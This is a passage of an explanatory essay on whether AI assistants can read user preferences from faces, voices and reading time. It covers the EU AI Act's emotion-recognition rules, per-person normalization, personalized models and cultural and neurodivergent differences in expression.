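Microsoft once sold software that inferred emotions from faces. Barrett and colleagues quote its website as saying that the emotions its Emotion API detected were "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022, the company announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its Azure face service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalizing across regions and groups, and privacy. The decision shows that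 a large vendor took the sceptics' objections seriously, though it was a business decision and adds no new evidence about faces.

The European Union wrote part of the sceptics' view into law in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Recital 44, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, gives the reasons for the ban, listing limited reliability, lack of specificity, and limited generalizability as key shortcomings, the same three that Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019. It also mentions discrimination, intrusion, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students.

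The ban exempts medical and safety uses, such as systems for therapy. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects a tired driver. A tutor shown at the 2026 World AI Conference is meant to adapt to a student's mood. A school in the EU that used a tutor like this would probably break the law if the tutor inferred that mood from the student's face or voice.

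The same tutor would be legal at home. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as ensuring data quality and human oversight. Article 50 also requires anyone who deploys such a system to inform the people exposed to it. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for both sets of duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties for this category until December 2027 at the latest, but keeping the ban and the duty to inform users in place. On that timetable, a company whose assistant infers emotions from its European customers' faces already has to tell them. The scientific doubts in recital 44 apply equally at home, but the law relies mainly on disclosure and safeguards there.

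The Act may not cover systems that infer preferences without inferring emotions. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Its examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, so a system that labels a smile "satisfied" fits the definition. A model like the one trained on IFLLM, which predicts the preferred reply directly from scrolling and reading time, probably doesn't. EMPATHIC's network is harder to classify because it used faces but predicted rewards instead of emotions. A developer might be able to avoid the rules by removing the emotion labels, though the camera would still be on and a polite smile would be just as misleading.

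## The case for learning each person's own signals

A polite smile misleads any system that assumes smiles mean the same thing from everyone, whether or not the system labels emotions. The third view is that a person's reaction can be understood only by comparing it with their usual behaviour, so an assistant should learn that behaviour and ask when it is unsure. People on both sides of the argument have shown some support for this view. Barrett and colleagues thought that analysing each person separately might help, and Cui and colleagues expected training on specific users to work better than using a single network.

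An assistant can learn how much Ines usually smiles from recordings alone, but to learn whether her smiles go with replies she likes, it needs her to tell it, at least sometimes, what she wanted.

### Scaling reactions to the person

*Baseline normalization* deals with how much someone usually smiles. It rescales a signal by the mean and spread of the same person or group before interpreting it. For one person, the formula is:

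z = (x − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

Here x is the raw score of a new reaction, and the standard deviation measures how much that person's scores usually vary. A z of 1 means the reaction scored one standard deviation above the person's own average.

Suppose that software scores smiles from 0 to 1 for two users, Paolo, who is expressive, and Marit, who is reserved.

| User | Mean | Standard deviation | Score for a new reply | z |
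|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Marit | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

A system that counts every score above 0.5 as approval would classify Paolo as liking most replies and Marit as liking none. After scaling, their reactions to the new reply are equally strong.

Subtracting the mean corrects a shifted baseline, because a mouth that turns down at rest lowers every score by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects a weak signal, but only if the signal isn't also noisy. If flicker in the camera image alone moves Marit's score by 0.03, dividing enlarges the effect of the flicker along with that of her smile.

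The formula also treats a person's average reaction as neutral. Someone who is delighted with nearly every reply and someone who dislikes nearly every reply both have an average z of zero. An older method for faces makes a similar assumption. *Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture* (2021) reports that Baltrušaitis and colleagues subtracted each person's median because they assumed many of the images showed a neutral face.

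A developer can record a neutral sample of each person instead of guessing. In *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on other people to convert one person's facial features into another's while keeping the expression, then adapted it to each new person using a short video of their neutral face. The model matched or beat competing methods on four video collections. For voices, *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) reports that one neutral recording noticeably improved emotion recognition, and one to three labelled recordings per emotion improved it further.

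Developers can also scale by group, such as by country, or refit a model on older faces, but an unusual member of the group then gets a correction meant for more typical members.

On its first day with a user, an assistant has no personal average to subtract from that user's signals. In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with wrist sensors that measure skin conductance, a sign of stress. They scaled each new wearer's signal with statistics either from other people or from the wearer's complete recording. The complete recording includes data from after the moment being classified, which a device in use would not have. Only five of 50 published studies on the same dataset stated where their scaling statistics came from, so some of the accuracy reported in this literature may depend on data about the wearer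 that a new device would lack.

### Reversed and missing signals

Scaling never changes which reactions are above a person's average. If Ines's smiles average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a polite smile of 0.60 gets a z-score of 2, which raises the system's confidence that she enjoyed the lecture on bacteria. The system should flip the sign, but this can't be inferred from her smiles alone. It needs explicit feedback on some of the replies she reacted to, or another channel, such as pointer data showing that she stopped scrolling after the first line.

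When a signal is missing, the only fix is to use another channel. A taped-over webcam, for example, provides no value of x for the formula. If the software stores the missing values as a constant, their standard deviation is zero, and dividing by it is impossible.

A system may adapt poorly if it labels its own data. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared 11 ways of adapting a model to new speech without labels. Methods that treated the model's own guesses as correct, or pushed it to be more confident, generally failed. They assume that every recording has one clear emotion, but many recordings don't. With Ines, such a method would probably do harm even when her expression was clear, because the system's confident guesses about her smiles are wrong.

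### Personalized models in autism therapy

The best-documented test of personal models involved people whom general models are likely to misread. For *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) used cameras, a microphone and a wristband to record 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13 (17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia). Each child spent about 25 minutes with a small humanoid robot in a therapy session on recognizing and imitating emotions. Five experts watched the recordings and rated how pleasant each child's feelings seemed and how aroused and engaged the child was.

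The researchers first trained one network on all the children. They then split it into branches by country and gender and gave each child their own final layers. They trained these on 40% of the child's data, used 20% to choose settings, and tested on the rest.

| Agreement with the experts | Group model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 47% | 52% |
| Arousal | 57% | 60% |
| Engagement | 60% | 65% |
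| Average | 54% | 59% |

Five points is a modest gain for a method that needs ten minutes of expert-labelled video per child. The personalized model was significantly better at judging engagement for 31 of the 35 children, but better on all three measures for only 15. It did worse than the group model for some children, including two Japanese girls, because their branch of the network held too little data. The gains were largest for children whom the group model read moderately well. The children it read worst gained little, even though the main appeal of personalizing is that it should help people like them.

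The test was also easier than real use. Each child's data came from one session, and the random split may have put nearly identical moments in both the training and the test data. The labels were adults' judgements of how the children looked, not the children's own accounts, and they didn't measure preference.

Later results for personal models range from slight gains to large ones. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) reports 95.6% accuracy for personalized models against 69.9% for general ones. *Personalization of Affective Models Using Classical Machine Learning*, which used faces, found a slight advantage in most cases and none for some people. In *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026), a system based on tiny eye movements scored 75.5% on new people and 84.2% after training on a fifth of each person's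 data. That fifth was only about nine seconds, so calibration looks quick, but a few seconds from one short recording are weak evidence of how someone will react next month.

Progress with autistic users has been slow. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024), a systematic review, described the research as limited and insufficiently validated, and found almost no public datasets of autistic people.

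### Combining buttons with behaviour

All of those studies concern emotion. A cooking experiment at Yale measured preferences directly, though it used no faces or voices. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), participants assembled pizzas from ingredients that a robot arm handed them. They could press one of two buttons to approve or reject what the robot did. The robot also treated participants' actions as implicit feedback. For example, someone who put the cheese on before the sauce probably wanted the cheese handed over first.

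The model behind this assumes that people usually act on their preferences. The probability that a person chooses an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward measures how well the action fits the recipe and the person's preferences. If β is zero, the person acts at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose the action with the highest reward. The robot uses one β for a person's actions and another for their button presses, and these values determine how much weight it gives each kind of feedback.

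In 100 simulated collaborations, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.25 with feedback from buttons alone, 0.24 with feedback from actions alone and 0.15 with both. The 21 real participants were harder to learn from than the simulated people, who pressed a button after every step and never pressed the wrong one.

| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that conflict with them |
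|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and on the more practical measure, actions alone did slightly better than the combination. The evidence for combining feedback therefore comes mainly from the simulation. The calibration may be more useful for assistants. Each participant first made a practice pizza with a simple preference that the researchers already knew, and the researchers used it to fit that person's two β values. An assistant could do something similar by asking the user to judge its first few replies.

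Candon left faces out of this first version because they are hard to interpret. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she describes an earlier study in which a camera recorded people playing a version of Space Invaders with an agent. Their reactions predicted fairly well which of the agent's behaviours they preferred. But one player looked strikingly upset when she first lost a life, which had nothing to do with the agent. Even a perfect record of her usual expressions wouldn't have been enough to interpret that look correctly, because the system would also have needed information about what had just happened in the game.

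### Asking before acting

Under the third view, a system should also ask when it is unsure. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* with PAHF, a framework from Meta and two universities. A PAHF agent keeps written notes about each user. When a request is ambiguous and the notes don't resolve it, the agent asks a question, such as which drink the user prefers, and saves the answer. If it then gets something wrong, the user corrects it and the agent updates its notes.

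The users were simulated, mostly by language models playing written characters. Forty of them asked for help around a home or office, and 20 shopped online. After the agents had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed those preferences and let the agents learn again. The table shows how often each agent then succeeded on new tasks without further feedback.

| Agent | Home and office, original preferences | Home and office, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
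|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, though it also spared users many early mistakes. The most instructive result is the questions-only agent's 35.7%. Once that agent had confident notes, it stopped detecting ambiguity and rarely asked again, so it did worse than an agent with no memory after the home and office users changed their minds.

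PAHF learns from words, but a system that reads faces would have the same problem. Ines's polite smile looks like clear approval, so an assistant that asks only when it is unsure will never ask about it. It would also have to check some of its confident guesses, perhaps on randomly chosen replies. The simulated users also answered every question and readily corrected their agents, which real people often don't do. Candon found that players absorbed in a game gave a robot little feedback.

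### The cost of calibration

If Ines rates one reply in fifty and gets ten replies a day, collecting thirty labels takes five months. Even that may not be enough. If her smiles suggest the opposite of her rating 64% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority of 31 labels would reveal the reversal about 95% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, the chance falls to about 71%. These estimates cover only smiles, and they assume that her smile means the same thing in response to a joke as to a recipe.

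Once a user has rated thirty replies, the assistant may not need to read their face, because the ratings have probably shown whether they like long answers. The results of Chang and colleagues give little reason to expect a shortcut, since telling their model who the user was didn't improve its predictions. Calibration is worthwhile only if it helps the assistant interpret many later reactions to things the user hasn't rated. It also goes out of date. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (2026) notes that signals change between sessions and with the way the glasses sit on the face. It also calls gathering many labelled expressions from every new user impractical.

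The work of correcting the assistant falls mainly on the people whom the default model misreads. If the default is right about Paolo 90% of the time and about Ines 60% of the time, Ines has four times as many mistakes to correct. Nonverbal feedback was meant to save her that effort. If she gives up, the average accuracy across users may hardly change. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that adapting a speech system can raise its overall accuracy without improving it fairly for every group of speakers.

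Learning each person's signals also creates a privacy risk. A file recording that someone's face barely moves, that their voice is flat and that they seldom look at the screen could suggest a disability or an illness to anyone who obtains it. Rudovic and colleagues' network even took therapists' ratings of each child's autism as an input, and those ratings strongly influenced its estimates of engagement. The risk remains without a camera. The smart glasses used neither a camera nor a microphone, but the researchers still regard inferences about the wearer's expressions as sensitive personal data. A company could keep the profile on the user's own device, or store only a mean and a standard deviation, though a very low standard deviation for smiling would still show that the person's smile barely varies.

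### Letting users control the channels

An easier way to learn what someone's reactions mean is to let them explain. An assistant could list the channels it uses, let people choose among them or switch them off, and accept corrections such as "I smile when I'm being polite". One such correction could replace many ratings. The woman whose mouth turns down at rest could turn off the face channel and keep the reading-time channel on.

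Such controls would have to change how the system interprets reactions. The audio-sharing settings from Google and OpenAI only limit what the companies may use for training. When a user switches a channel off, the system must also leave the missing signal out of its estimates.

It is unclear how many people would use these settings, as there seem to be no published figures on how often users switch off or correct a nonverbal channel. Users rate few replies, which suggests that most would leave the settings alone, although switching off a camera once takes much less effort than rating replies for months. The closest evidence comes from the therapy study, in which some children refused to wear the wristband. At least one kind of data was missing from 48% of the recordings, partly for that reason and partly because faces were out of view. Many people also have little idea what their face does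 while they read, so they can't correct signals they don't notice.

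## Whether culture changes the meaning of an expression or only its intensity

People who grew up in one country may show the same feelings as people elsewhere but less strongly, or the same expression may mean different things in the two places. Baseline normalization can correct for differences in strength but not for differences in meaning. Nearly all the research on this is about what people feel, not which replies they want from an assistant.

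### Smiling in front of an experimenter

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea of display rules. Engelmann and Pogosyan (2013) write in *Emotion perception across cultures* that people following these rules may exaggerate an expression, tone it down, neutralize it, qualify it with another expression or mask it completely. An assistant gets a weak signal from a toned-down expression and a reversed one from a masked expression.

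The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that showed stressful films to American and Japanese students, both alone and with an experimenter in the room. Alone, the two groups made similar faces. In front of the experimenter, the Japanese students were more likely to smile to hide their negative feelings, while the Americans tended to keep showing theirs. The experiment is about fifty years old and had only 50 participants, but it shows how much an expression can depend on who is watching.

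Masking can also take a moment to begin. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 84 Olympic athletes who had just won or lost a match. Their first expressions were similar across cultures. Within a few seconds, athletes from collectivist cultures, which emphasize group harmony, masked their feelings more than athletes from individualist ones, which emphasize self-expression. An assistant might therefore learn most from a user's first reaction, but that reaction is hard to identify because a reader forms an opinion of a reply over a minute or more, whereas a match ends at a definite moment.

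David Matsumoto and his colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about display rules. According to *Children’s Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts*, people in every country reported regulating their expressions. Individualist and collectivist countries differed in which emotions people thought they should show to members of their own group and to outsiders. *Emotion displays in media* reports that people in more individualist countries approved more of expressing emotion overall, and that a meta-analysis of 190 studies found the same pattern. These surveys measure what people think is appropriate, which may differ from the expressions they actually make.

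The pattern also has exceptions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a survey of 598 people by Salvador and colleagues, in which Latin Americans rated themselves as more expressive than European Americans did. Latin American cultures are usually classed as collectivist, so a developer who assumed that users in all collectivist countries are reserved would misjudge users in Mexico and Chile. Expressiveness also depends on the audience. In another study, Iranian children hid their emotions from family members more than Dutch children did, but hid them from other children less. It is unclear which of these audiences an assistant most resembles.

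### Who labels the faces

People tend to recognize emotions more accurately in members of their own cultural group, a pattern known as the *in-group advantage*. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found it across many emotions in a 2002 meta-analysis. One explanation is that each culture has its own nonverbal "accent", which its members learn to understand.

Software learns from pictures and recordings that people have labeled. If the annotators come from a different culture than the people in the pictures, they will probably make more mistakes. The software then learns those mistakes, and a test that uses the same annotators' labels counts them as correct.

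Annotators also differ in how they infer feelings from expressions. Matsumoto and colleagues asked Americans and Japanese to rate both how strong an expression looked and how strongly the person felt. Americans thought people with intense expressions felt less than they showed, while Japanese participants thought people with faint expressions felt more than they showed. Each group seems to have adjusted for the display rules it knew. The labels therefore depend partly on whether a developer asks annotators how happy someone looks or how happy that person is.

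### 45,231 reactions to short videos

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that cultures differ mainly in the intensity of expressions. Participants watched short videos of subjects such as babies, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes while a webcam recorded them. They then chose the emotions they had felt from a list of 34 and rated the strength of each. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, most of them from North America and Europe, and the Japanese survey had 61. Together, the surveys produced 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos. The Japanese participants watched an average of 274 videos each, compared with 31 for the English-language participants.

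American annotators and a neural network scored the emotions that each face seemed to show. The researchers then trained simple linear models to predict the average feelings a video's viewers reported from their average expression. To test whether the relationship between expressions and feelings carried over between countries, they trained a model on data from one country and tested it on data from the other. They repeated this after normalizing the expression scores within each country. The table shows the correlations between predicted and reported feelings.

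| Model trained in | Tested in | Original scores | Normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 0.70 | – |
| Japan | Japan | 0.80 | – |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The American model was useless in Japan without normalization, but with it the model predicted feelings there nearly as well as it had in the United States. Across both countries, models from the other country explained 16% as much of the variation in feelings as local models did before normalization, and 81% as much after. Cowen and colleagues conclude that the countries differ mostly in how intensely people display an expression rather than in what it means.

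Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan, while a few others were slightly more pronounced in Japan. This unevenness probably explains why the American model failed so badly, since a change that affected every score equally would have little effect on a correlation. A developer would therefore have to adjust the sensitivity for each expression separately instead of raising it for all Japanese faces. Normalization made almost no difference to comparisons among the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland and Portugal.

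English-language and Japanese ratings of how the same videos made viewers feel also agreed more on some scales than on others. They correlated at over 0.9 for many specific emotions, including amusement and interest. The correlation was 0.74 for pleasantness and about zero for arousal, although far fewer people gave these two ratings. A system that reduces every reaction to a label like "positive, 0.7" therefore discards the information that is more comparable between the two groups.

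### From averages to one person

These correlations describe averages over many viewers, but an assistant usually has one user reacting once to each reply. When the researchers used a single person's recording to predict what the average viewer in that country felt, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. These correspond to about 58% and 54% accuracy in guessing whether a feeling was stronger or weaker than usual, by the same rough conversion used earlier for faces and feelings.

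Part of the reason is that people react differently to the same video, so one person's face is a poor guide to the average. The paper's formula shows how many recordings are needed:

share captured = N × s / (1 − s + N × s)

Here N is the number of people, and s is the share of the relevant variation in average expression that one person's recording captures. That share was 14.5% in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Capturing half of the variation therefore requires about six Americans but 31 Japanese people. The study averaged only 5.6 Japanese recordings per video, enough to capture about 15%. The researchers corrected for this statistically, so the 0.80 and 0.67 in the table estimate what a much larger Japanese sample would show.

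A single recording of someone might predict that person's feelings better than the average viewer's. The researchers found that 70% of what expressions explained about individuals' reports of their feelings was unique to the individual. But they couldn't say how accurate such predictions are, because they didn't know how reliable those reports were.

The instructions also limit what the study shows about display rules. Participants watched alone, and the researchers told them to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction after some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions. People reading an assistant's reply would have no such instruction, and they may well hold back in front of a webcam even when alone.

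The study's methods could also have made the countries look more alike than they are. The annotators were in the United States, and the neural network had learned from labels by English speakers in India, so both could easily have missed distinctions that only Japanese viewers would make. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the analysis to find what the cultures share, and that a different design might reveal more differences.

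Cowen and several of his co-authors work for Hume AI, and others work for Google. Hume AI describes the study on its website and benefits if a simple adjustment makes expressions comparable across countries. That is a good reason to replicate the study independently with more than 61 Japanese participants, but it doesn't explain the change from 0.01 to 0.67.

### Evidence that meanings differ too

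The review by Gallant and colleagues partly supports the conclusion about intensity. It covers 21 studies of the expressions that people in different cultures make, rather than recognize. Spontaneous expressions were largely shared, with differences mainly in how often and how strongly people made them. Posed expressions varied more. All four studies that examined only posed expressions found cultural differences, compared with 8 of the 14 that examined only spontaneous ones.

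The 21 studies provide less evidence than their number might suggest. Five come from one research group's work with infants and three-year-olds, and two analyse the same 84 Olympic athletes. Many studies also treat nationality as culture, which ignores differences within a country. The largest study is more relevant to assistants, because it used video recordings of 740,984 adults in 12 countries watching advertisements. People in individualist countries furrowed their brows more overall. If a system treats a furrowed brow as a complaint, it may infer that users in those countries are harder to please.

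Recognition software learns from many posed expressions, which vary more between cultures than any other kind. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged 46.5% of a sample of pictures from the AffectNet web collection and 35.3% of a sample from RAF-DB to be posed, based on signs such as a plain studio background or a recognizable actor. Both collections supposedly show natural behaviour.

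The best-known challenge to the idea that facial expressions have universal meanings is a 2012 experiment by Rachael Jack and colleagues. They showed 15 European and 15 Chinese participants computer-generated faces that made random combinations of muscle movements. The participants said which of six emotions each face expressed, if any, and how intensely. From thousands of answers, the researchers worked out which movements each person associated with each emotion.

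*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that the European participants associated each emotion with a distinct set of facial movements, while the Chinese participants' sets overlapped. The Europeans relied more on the mouth and lower face, and the Chinese participants more on the eyes and upper face. East Asian participants also associated emotional intensity with early movements of the eyes, according to the University of Glasgow's *Darwin was wrong*. A system that relies mainly on the mouth might therefore miss what an East Asian observer would notice.

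This experiment measured what people expect an emotion to look like, which may differ from what their own faces do. For *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) asked 65 Japanese adults to act out emotional scenarios and to copy photographs of standard expressions. According to the review, they made the standard expressions more clearly when copying photographs than when acting. Departing from the standard expressions isn't necessarily a Japanese trait, since Le Mau's professional actors did so too.

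Jack's group has since moved towards a position between the two extremes. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026) describes a later study of more than 60 emotions, which found four basic patterns of movement that Western European and East Asian participants shared, along with accents specific to each culture. Both groups associated delight with smiling and raised cheeks, and rage with a wrinkled nose and bared teeth. But the Western participants associated a gaping mouth with delight, while the East Asian participants associated it with rage, a difference that adjusting the intensity of the gape would not correct.

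In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) found that adjusting models for each culture's "accent" reduced a Western bias, so the models better predicted how Western and East Asian observers would categorize faces.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cowen and colleagues also measured facial movements directly, and the movements that went with each emotion correlated at 0.84 between the United States and Japan. That correlation still allows for accents, and one of the clearest exceptions was interest, which the Japanese participants showed more intensely with both their eyes and their mouths. An assistant probably needs to recognize interest more often than disgust or fear, so the high overall correlation may overstate how well the assistant would work.

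### A polite smile after normalization

The video study couldn't show what normalization does to masking smiles, because its participants had little reason to mask their feelings. Suppose smile scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the United States, and a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in Japan. Aiko, who grew up in Japan, gives a small smile of pleasure at a useful reply and a polite smile at a reply that got her question wrong.

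| Aiko's smile | Score | On the American scale | On the Japanese scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 0.30 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 0.40 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

On the American scale, the system infers that she disliked both replies. On the Japanese scale, it interprets her pleased smile correctly but treats her polite smile as the strongest evidence of approval. Rescaling can't change which smile ranks higher, so the adjustment that corrects for a weak signal also amplifies one whose meaning is reversed.

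People in Japan smile both when they are pleased and when they are displeased, so a model trained on Japanese users' own ratings can't simply learn to reverse the meaning of a smile. If it can't distinguish the two kinds of smile, it will average them and treat smiles as weak evidence of preference. To distinguish them, it needs other evidence, such as what the user typed next.

### Voices

The in-group advantage extends to voices. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Zhang and Pell (2022) played short recordings to 24 Canadian and 23 Chinese listeners. The speakers expressed anger, fear, happiness or sadness in English, Mandarin or Hindi, but their sentences were nonsense, so the listeners had to judge the emotion from the voice. The table shows their accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect, adjusted so that listeners gained nothing by overusing one answer.

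| Listeners | English | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Each group did best in its own language. Both groups found Hindi hardest, but native speakers had also recognized the Hindi recordings less well in earlier tests, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap. The Chinese listeners were living in Montreal and most spoke some English, which may have raised their score on English.

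The gap was especially large for mild happiness. Canadian listeners scored 0.56 for mildly happy voices in English but 0.23 in Mandarin, while Chinese listeners scored 0.69 in Mandarin and 0.29 in English. Both groups recognized mild anger fairly well in the other's language, with scores of 0.64 and 0.63. A voice system with the same weakness would record a foreign speaker's complaints but miss much of their quiet satisfaction, so it would learn more about what that person dislikes than about what they like.

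These results come from human listeners judging speakers who expressed emotions on request. Software trained on many languages might do better, but it also has to separate emotion from the ordinary sound of a language. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, for example, so pitch changes that suggest excitement in an English speaker may be normal in Mandarin. In contrast to the findings on faces, Zhang and Pell found no sign that the two groups allowed for different display rules. Both groups thought speakers felt at least as strongly as they sounded.

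### Reading in a second language

Language also affects reading time, a cue that an assistant can use without seeing a face or hearing a voice. People usually read more slowly in a second language, so an assistant that treats time spent as a sign of liking may overestimate how much second-language readers like its replies.

Suppose first-language readers spend 60 seconds on a typical English reply, and Aiko spends 75 seconds on the same reply. If the system counts anything over 70 seconds as approval, it will infer that she likes most of what she reads. Comparing her reading times with her own average corrects this shifted baseline. If she asks some questions in Japanese and others in English, the system needs a separate average for each language. With only one, it would infer that she prefers the English replies.

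A bigger problem arises when replies differ in difficulty. If Aiko gets one reply in plain English and another full of idioms, she may spend 60 seconds on the first and 100 on the second because she has to work out what the idioms mean. She prefers the plain one, but a system that treats longer reading time as a sign of preference would infer the opposite. Comparing her reading time with her own average doesn't help, because the difficult reply did take her longer than usual. If the system acts on this inference, the next reply she gets will contain more idioms and take her even longer to read.

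How far a second-language reader gets into a reply may be a better signal than how long she takes, although a conscientious reader will also finish a difficult text. A system could also estimate her reading time from the reply's vocabulary and her usual speed in that language, and consider only how much her actual time differs from the estimate. It is unclear how large the problem is in practice, because Chang and colleagues reported no separate results for second-language readers in IFLLM. Second-language speakers may also pause longer to find a word, which makes a voice assistant more likely to interrupt them.

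### Recognition models tested on several groups

Recent tests try to measure how much culture affects the accuracy of expression-recognition software. For *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) assembled GCC-FER, a collection of 23,934 video clips of people they classed as African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian. Annotators labelled each clip with one of seven expressions. The researchers trained a separate model for each group and averaged its accuracy over the seven expressions, giving rare and common ones equal weight. Average accuracy was 63.1% for the Caucasian group, 60.6% for the East Asian, 60.4% for the African and 58.3% for the South Asian.

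These gaps are modest, but they don't show how well a model trained on one group would work on another, a situation that users of a commercial product are more likely to face. The researchers also trained a single model on all four groups. It scored 54.2% without information about the group and 61.7% when it used each group's typical facial movements to scale and shift its internal measurements. This resembles normalization, except that the model learned how much to adjust.

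The gain may not come entirely from culture. The African and South Asian clips came from YouTube, while the Caucasian and East Asian ones came from DFEW, an existing collection of film clips, so identifying the group also gave the model information about the kind of video. The method helped within DFEW too, where it raised accuracy averaged across expressions from 53.1% to 63.9%. But accuracy over all clips rose only from 62.7% to 65.2%, so most of the benefit was for rarer expressions.

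*Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. The simulation compared software trained on posed photographs of Japanese women with software trained on posed photographs from a Swedish collection. Accuracy fell in different ways as the pictures became blurrier, but the researchers acknowledge that the collections also differ in lighting and resolution. Tests like these can't show how much of the variation in performance comes from cultural differences in expression.

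### Culture and the apparent race of a face

Another limitation of GCC-FER is that annotators and software assigned people to groups by appearance, which is a poor guide to culture. A woman whose grandparents moved from Korea to Brazil may follow Brazilian display rules, and a system that applies an East Asian correction to her face will then overestimate how strongly she is reacting. Because of her apparent race, software can interpret her expression differently from her neighbours' even when the expressions are the same.

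Khan and Stinson tested this second kind of error. They ran two recognition models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on a large collection of faces that annotators had labelled by apparent race. They examined samples of the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and counted how many were smiling. The share was 23.4% for White faces, 33% for Black faces and 35.6% for East Asian faces.

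These figures show that the negative labels were less trustworthy for Black and East Asian faces. They don't measure the chance that software will misread a smile, which also depends on how many people in each group were smiling and how often the models chose a negative label. Neutral faces showed a similar pattern, making up 32.7% of the negative labels for White faces and 51.2% for Black faces. For an assistant, this would be a shifted baseline caused by the software, not the user.

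The likely remedies also differ. Only 4% of the training pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones, so better training data might help, although they could not establish that this imbalance caused the errors. Correcting for display rules would not address the problem, because a Black American and a White American may follow the same rules and still receive different labels.

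To separate the effect of culture from that of appearance, researchers need people who share a culture but look different, and people who look similar but come from different cultures. *Infants are sensitive to cultural differences in emotions at 11 months* describes a study that did this with the expressions of three groups of mothers: White Australians, Australians of East Asian descent and Japanese. Comparing the two Australian groups isolates the effect of appearance, and comparing the Australians of East Asian descent with the Japanese isolates the effect of culture. The study tested babies, but developers could test recognition software with faces from the same three groups.

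## Autism and other neurodivergence

Two sisters raised in the same house with the same display rules may still show pleasure differently if one of them is autistic, and a system that corrects only for culture would treat them alike. Autism is a lifelong condition that affects social communication and often how a person processes sounds, light and touch. It is one form of *neurodivergence*, a broad term for minds that work differently from most people's, which also covers attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and dyslexia.

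As with culture, the research mostly concerns emotion, not which replies people prefer.

### Similar feelings, different scores

*Discrepancies between feeling and expressing* (2026), published in the journal *Autism*, is the closest test of the question. Foster, Dunn and colleagues filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults as they recounted events that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. Both groups reported feeling the emotions about equally strongly as they relived them. The researchers then used commercial software from iMotions to classify how positive or negative each expression looked. The software more often scored mild expressions as neutral for autistic participants and as positive for non-autistic participants.

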